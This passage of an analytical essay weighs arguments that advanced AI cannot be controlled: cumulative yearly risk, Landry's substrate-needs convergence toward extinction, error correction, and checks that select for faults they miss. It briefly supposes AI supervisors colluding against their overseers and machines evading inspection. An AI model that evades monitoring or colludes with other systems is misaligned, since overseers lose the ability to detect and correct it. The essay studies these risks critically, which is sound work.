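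### Is imperfect control unsafe?

The argument depends most on premise 5. Yampolskiy writes that where AI could threaten humanity's existence, "there is no such thing as partial safety". Taken literally, this would make a machine with a one-in-a-billion chance of ending humanity no safer than one with an even chance. He departs from this elsewhere in the same paper, suggesting that people could give up some capability in return for some control, and that the resulting system could be very beneficial and "present only a limited degree of risk". *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2022), the journal version of the paper, concludes that advanced AI can't be *fully* controlled, which is premise 4 and not the argument's final conclusion.

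*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets a more practical standard. If safety depends on people stepping in, they need enough information to recognise a problem, enough time to respond and a workable way to stop or limit the machine. They don't need to approve every action, because limited permissions, automatic monitoring and rehearsed responses can provide much of the protection. People can fail this standard while appearing to be in charge. A manager may approve decisions without being able to judge them, and a company may have the authority to shut a system down but no acceptable way to keep essential services running without it.

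A better argument for premise 5 is that nobody can learn from a failure that kills everyone, and a small risk that people take repeatedly may add up to a large one.

### How small risks add up

Let p₁ be the chance of a catastrophe in the first year, p₂ the chance in the second year if there was none in the first, and so on. The chance of a catastrophe within N years is then

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_N)

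The total depends heavily on how the yearly risk changes:

| Yearly risk | Total over 100 years | Total over 1,000 years | Total over unlimited time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1% | 63% | 99.996% | 100% |
| Always one in a million | 0.01% | 0.1% | 100% |
| 1% divided by the number of the year | 5.1% | 7.2% | 100% |
| 1% at first, then half as much each year | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |

In the last row, the yearly risks are 1%, 0.5%, 0.25% and so on. Their sum never exceeds 2%, so a machine can pose some risk every year and still probably never cause a catastrophe. In general, the chance of avoiding catastrophe forever is above zero if the yearly risks have a finite sum and none of them is 100%.

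A falling risk isn't always enough. In the third row, the risk keeps falling, to 0.5% in the second year and 0.01% in the hundredth, but the yearly risks add up without limit, so a catastrophe is eventually certain. Even so, the overall chance of a catastrophe in that row would take about 10⁴³ years to reach 63%.

Writers who say that AI can't be safe in the long term therefore need to say how long they mean. *Limits to Control*, a description of the research field that Landry and Ellen work in, takes "long term" to mean hundreds of years in practice. Ellen's *Fundamental Controllability Limits* takes it to mean over a thousand. Keeping the total risk below 1% for a thousand years would require a constant risk of about one in 100,000 a year, which is demanding but not zero.

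It may also be better to measure risk per rewrite than per year. If a machine rewrites itself every day, and each rewrite has a 0.1% chance of going disastrously wrong, the total chance of disaster reaches 63% after 1,000 rewrites, in less than three years. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk whom Yampolskiy quotes, took this into account when he wrote that a proof of impossibility could show that no machine can modify itself many times with a "bounded low cumulative failure probability". Such a proof would have to rule out risks that shrink fast enough to keep the total low, as in the last row of the table. Yampolskiy's paper doesn't do this, but Landry tries to.

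### The drift toward what machines need

Ellen sets out Landry's argument in *The convergent dynamic we missed* and calls it *substrate-needs convergence*. The substrate is the material that a machine consists of. The argument concerns fully autonomous AI, meaning machinery that keeps learning and can maintain and replace all its own parts without people. In outline:

1. The parts of such machinery affect their surroundings in far more ways than any built-in control system can detect, predict and correct.
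2. Some of the uncorrected effects help the parts that cause them to last or to multiply.
3. Those parts become more common, and their effects build up, even if no machine plans this.
4. Artificial parts need conditions that people can't survive.
5. So the environment drifts toward those conditions until everyone is dead.

If this is right, giving a machine a good goal won't make it safe, because selection acts on the machine's parts regardless of that goal. Landry estimates that the process would cause extinction across the whole ecosystem in less than 500 years.

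Step 1 is almost certainly true, but it is also true of ordinary control systems. A thermostat doesn't track each draught in a room, and it doesn't need to, because it measures the temperature they all affect. A control system could likewise monitor the air, water and temperature that people need without tracing every cause of change. Ellen objects, with some justification, that temperature is a misleading example because people also depend on countless subtler conditions. Refrigerators leaked CFC gases for about 40 years before chemists realised, in 1974, that the gases could destroy the ozone layer. But governments then agreed to phase them out, so people can still discover and act on a harm that has gone unnoticed for decades.

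Besides step 1, the argument needs the uncorrected effects to include lethal ones that no control system will ever catch in time. Ellen supports this by arguing that selection can act on every physical effect of the machinery, while control can act on only a tiny share of them. This comparison has the same weakness as the maxim that a controller must be as complex as what it controls. The number of uncorrected effects doesn't show how many of them threaten people, or whether the threatening ones are among those that help the parts to multiply.

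Steps 2 and 3 depend on heredity. Selection changes a population only if its members differ and pass their differences on. If every new part is built from one verified design rather than copied from parts already in use, a faulty part cannot pass on its fault unless it can alter the design or the factory. However, this protects a machine's hardware better than what it learns, because a learning machine is supposed to change.

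For step 4, Ellen points out that making silicon chips requires temperatures above 1,400°C and that computers run best when they are extremely cold, while people need something close to room temperature. But chip makers already reach these temperatures inside furnaces, in buildings where people work. Different needs cause a conflict only if the machines take too much of something that people also need, such as land or energy, or if they release something poisonous. A large enough population of machines might well do both, but such harm doesn't follow from what machines are made of.

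One critic on a web forum asked why failures should build up, since people and automatic systems in today's semiconductor factories notice errors and correct them before they kill all the workers. Ellen replied that these factories depend on human workers and on a much larger human economy. If a factory killed too many of its workers, the rest would refuse to work there. Machinery that needed no people would not face this pressure, and only its control systems would keep it safe. This is his strongest reply because it identifies a protection that full automation would remove, but it doesn't show that the control systems would fail without that protection.

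### Making errors as rare as one likes

Several critics have responded to Landry's argument by pointing to error correction. One commenter on *The convergent dynamic we missed* suggested that a superintelligent machine could run many copies of itself that constantly check each other's software and switch off any copy that has changed. The commenter expected selection to take exponentially long to make even one bit of corruption last.

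Theory supports this. Shannon proved that a suitable code can make errors as rare as desired at any transmission rate below a noisy line's capacity, even though the line stays just as noisy.

Repetition is a less efficient method, but it shows how quickly the chance of error can fall. Suppose a machine stores several copies of its goal, and each copy independently has a 1% chance of being corrupted during a year. At the end of the year, the machine compares the copies and restores any that differ from the majority.

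| Copies | Chance that the majority is wrong after a year |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 1 in 3,400 |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 9 | 1 in 82 million |

Each extra pair of copies cuts the risk by more than 95%. If the machine started with three copies and added two more every year, the total risk over unlimited time would be about 0.03%. Error correction can therefore produce the kind of shrinking risk that a proof of impossibility would have to rule out.

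The parts that count the votes can fail too. In the 1950s, the mathematician John von Neumann addressed this problem with a scheme in which a bundle of wires carries each signal. Unreliable parts repeatedly push the bundle back toward the value that most of its wires carry. If the parts fail rarely enough, and independently, a large enough bundle can make the chance of a wrong result as small as desired.

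### When the errors are not random

Both results depend on what causes the errors. Voting doesn't help against a design flaw that can corrupt every copy at once. If only one corruption in a hundred comes from such a flaw, the yearly risk can't fall below one in 10,000, even with a thousand copies.

Errors chosen by an adversary do more damage than random ones. A line that flips 30% of its digits at random can still carry about 119 bits in every 1,000 digits. If an adversary who knows the code can choose which 30% to flip, no code can be certain of distinguishing more than four messages, or 2 bits, however many digits are sent. The sender and receiver can recover most of the lost capacity if they share a secret way of scrambling the digits, since the adversary then can't tell which ones to attack. Overseers do something similar when they inspect a machine's work at times it can't predict.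 But this works only while the secret is kept, and secrets are harder to keep from a machine more capable than its overseers.

Landry's argument doesn't require anyone to intend an attack. Ellen points out that a system for correcting errors removes the harmful variants it can detect and leaves the others to spread, so it selects for variants that escape detection. Suppose a check misses one faulty program in 10,000. If a million faulty programs appear, 100 survive, all with faults the check can't detect. If they can copy themselves, their descendants will probably escape the check too, and running it again won't help. Random noise doesn't concentrate like this in the kinds of error a check misses. A different kind of check might still find the surviving programs, and those that can't copy themselves won't pass on their faults.

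Ellen's other objection, which applies even without selection, is that correcting flipped bits is very different from correcting a computer virus, a language model's false statements or the combined effects of many automated factories. A checksum can show that a file has changed because there is an original to compare it with. In *The control problem unsolved or unsolvable*, he describes a physicist who insisted that "super good error correction code" would solve everything, and complains of a gap in practical understanding. The complaint is fair for machines that keep learning. An errand agent can preserve its instructions perfectly for a thousand years, whether their goal is good or bad. But if it learns a new way to shop, no stored original shows whether the new way is safe.

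Gumbau Mezquita argues that a supervisor able to audit a general AI must itself be a general AI, so it needs a supervisor too, and no finite chain of supervisors gives an unconditional guarantee of safety. Such a chain could still make failures rare, provided the supervisors don't share blind spots or cooperate against the people they work for.

### Is there a proof?

The same commenter who suggested mutual checking also argued that an aligned superintelligence could notice the drift and respond, for example by keeping most of its machinery on other planets, or by warning people about the danger and then shutting itself down. Ellen answered that this assumes what is in dispute, because on Landry's account no such machine could stay aligned. The objection does assume that the machine starts out aligned. But Landry's argument is supposed to show that even an aligned machine would eventually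 drift, so a critic can fairly ask what would prevent it from correcting its course.

Another critic cited the survival of cows in India, where most Hindus have long refused to eat them, as evidence that a culture can resist a material incentive for many generations. Ellen replied that a few thousand years is short in evolutionary terms, that cows and people need much the same environment, and that machines would have to restrain themselves almost without exception. His last point is the most important, because the custom in India survives a few exceptions, whereas a few unrestrained machines might be enough to do enormous damage. The critic thought that arguments like Landry's could show at most that the problem is unsolvable in practice, not that it is logically unsolvable. Ellen said that being unsolvable in practice would be reason enough to restrict the development of AI.

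People who might otherwise agree with him care how certain the conclusion is. One critic asked a campaign group not to tie its case to the claim that extinction is more than 99% likely, because natural allies would have to disown part of its case. Another complained that the argument was called a "proof" but contained no formal mathematics. Ellen answered that he had never claimed a mathematical proof. He said that Landry had reasoned in a formal notation of his own, and that he himself had examined the argument and found it sound.

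Landry and Ellen did plan a mathematical version with Anders Sandberg, who studies long-term risks. *Formalize the hashiness model of AGI uncontainability*, Ellen's call for collaborators, acknowledges that dozens of results show limits to control but that no theorem in mathematical notation proves that AI is uncontainable. They planned to study a simple model in which one function represents the AI and another represents the system that keeps it aligned. Each function has a certain complexity and "hashiness", Sandberg's term for how thoroughly it mixes information. In a very hashy function, changing one bit of the input changes the output unpredictably. If an AI behaved like that, a much simpler control system might be unable to tell which of the AI's actions would be harmful.

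A theorem about this model could be correct and still not apply to the machines people build. An errand agent that buys similar dinners when given similar instructions is not very hashy, and its users would not want it to be. For the theorem to apply, someone would have to show that capable machines must be hashy in the ways that matter for safety.

The call for collaborators promised at least one draft paper by the following April. In June 2025, the programme of the *Limits to Control Workshop* in Louisville included a talk by Sandberg on theoretical limits to control, titled "Do any of them actually tell us anything?" The workshop's reading list included a forthcoming paper on control limits by Sandberg, Aybars Kocoglu and Thibaud Veron. No published version seems to have appeared by December 2026. A successful proof would have shown only that control systems can't contain an AI's effects,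 because the plan left the drift toward human extinction for later work.
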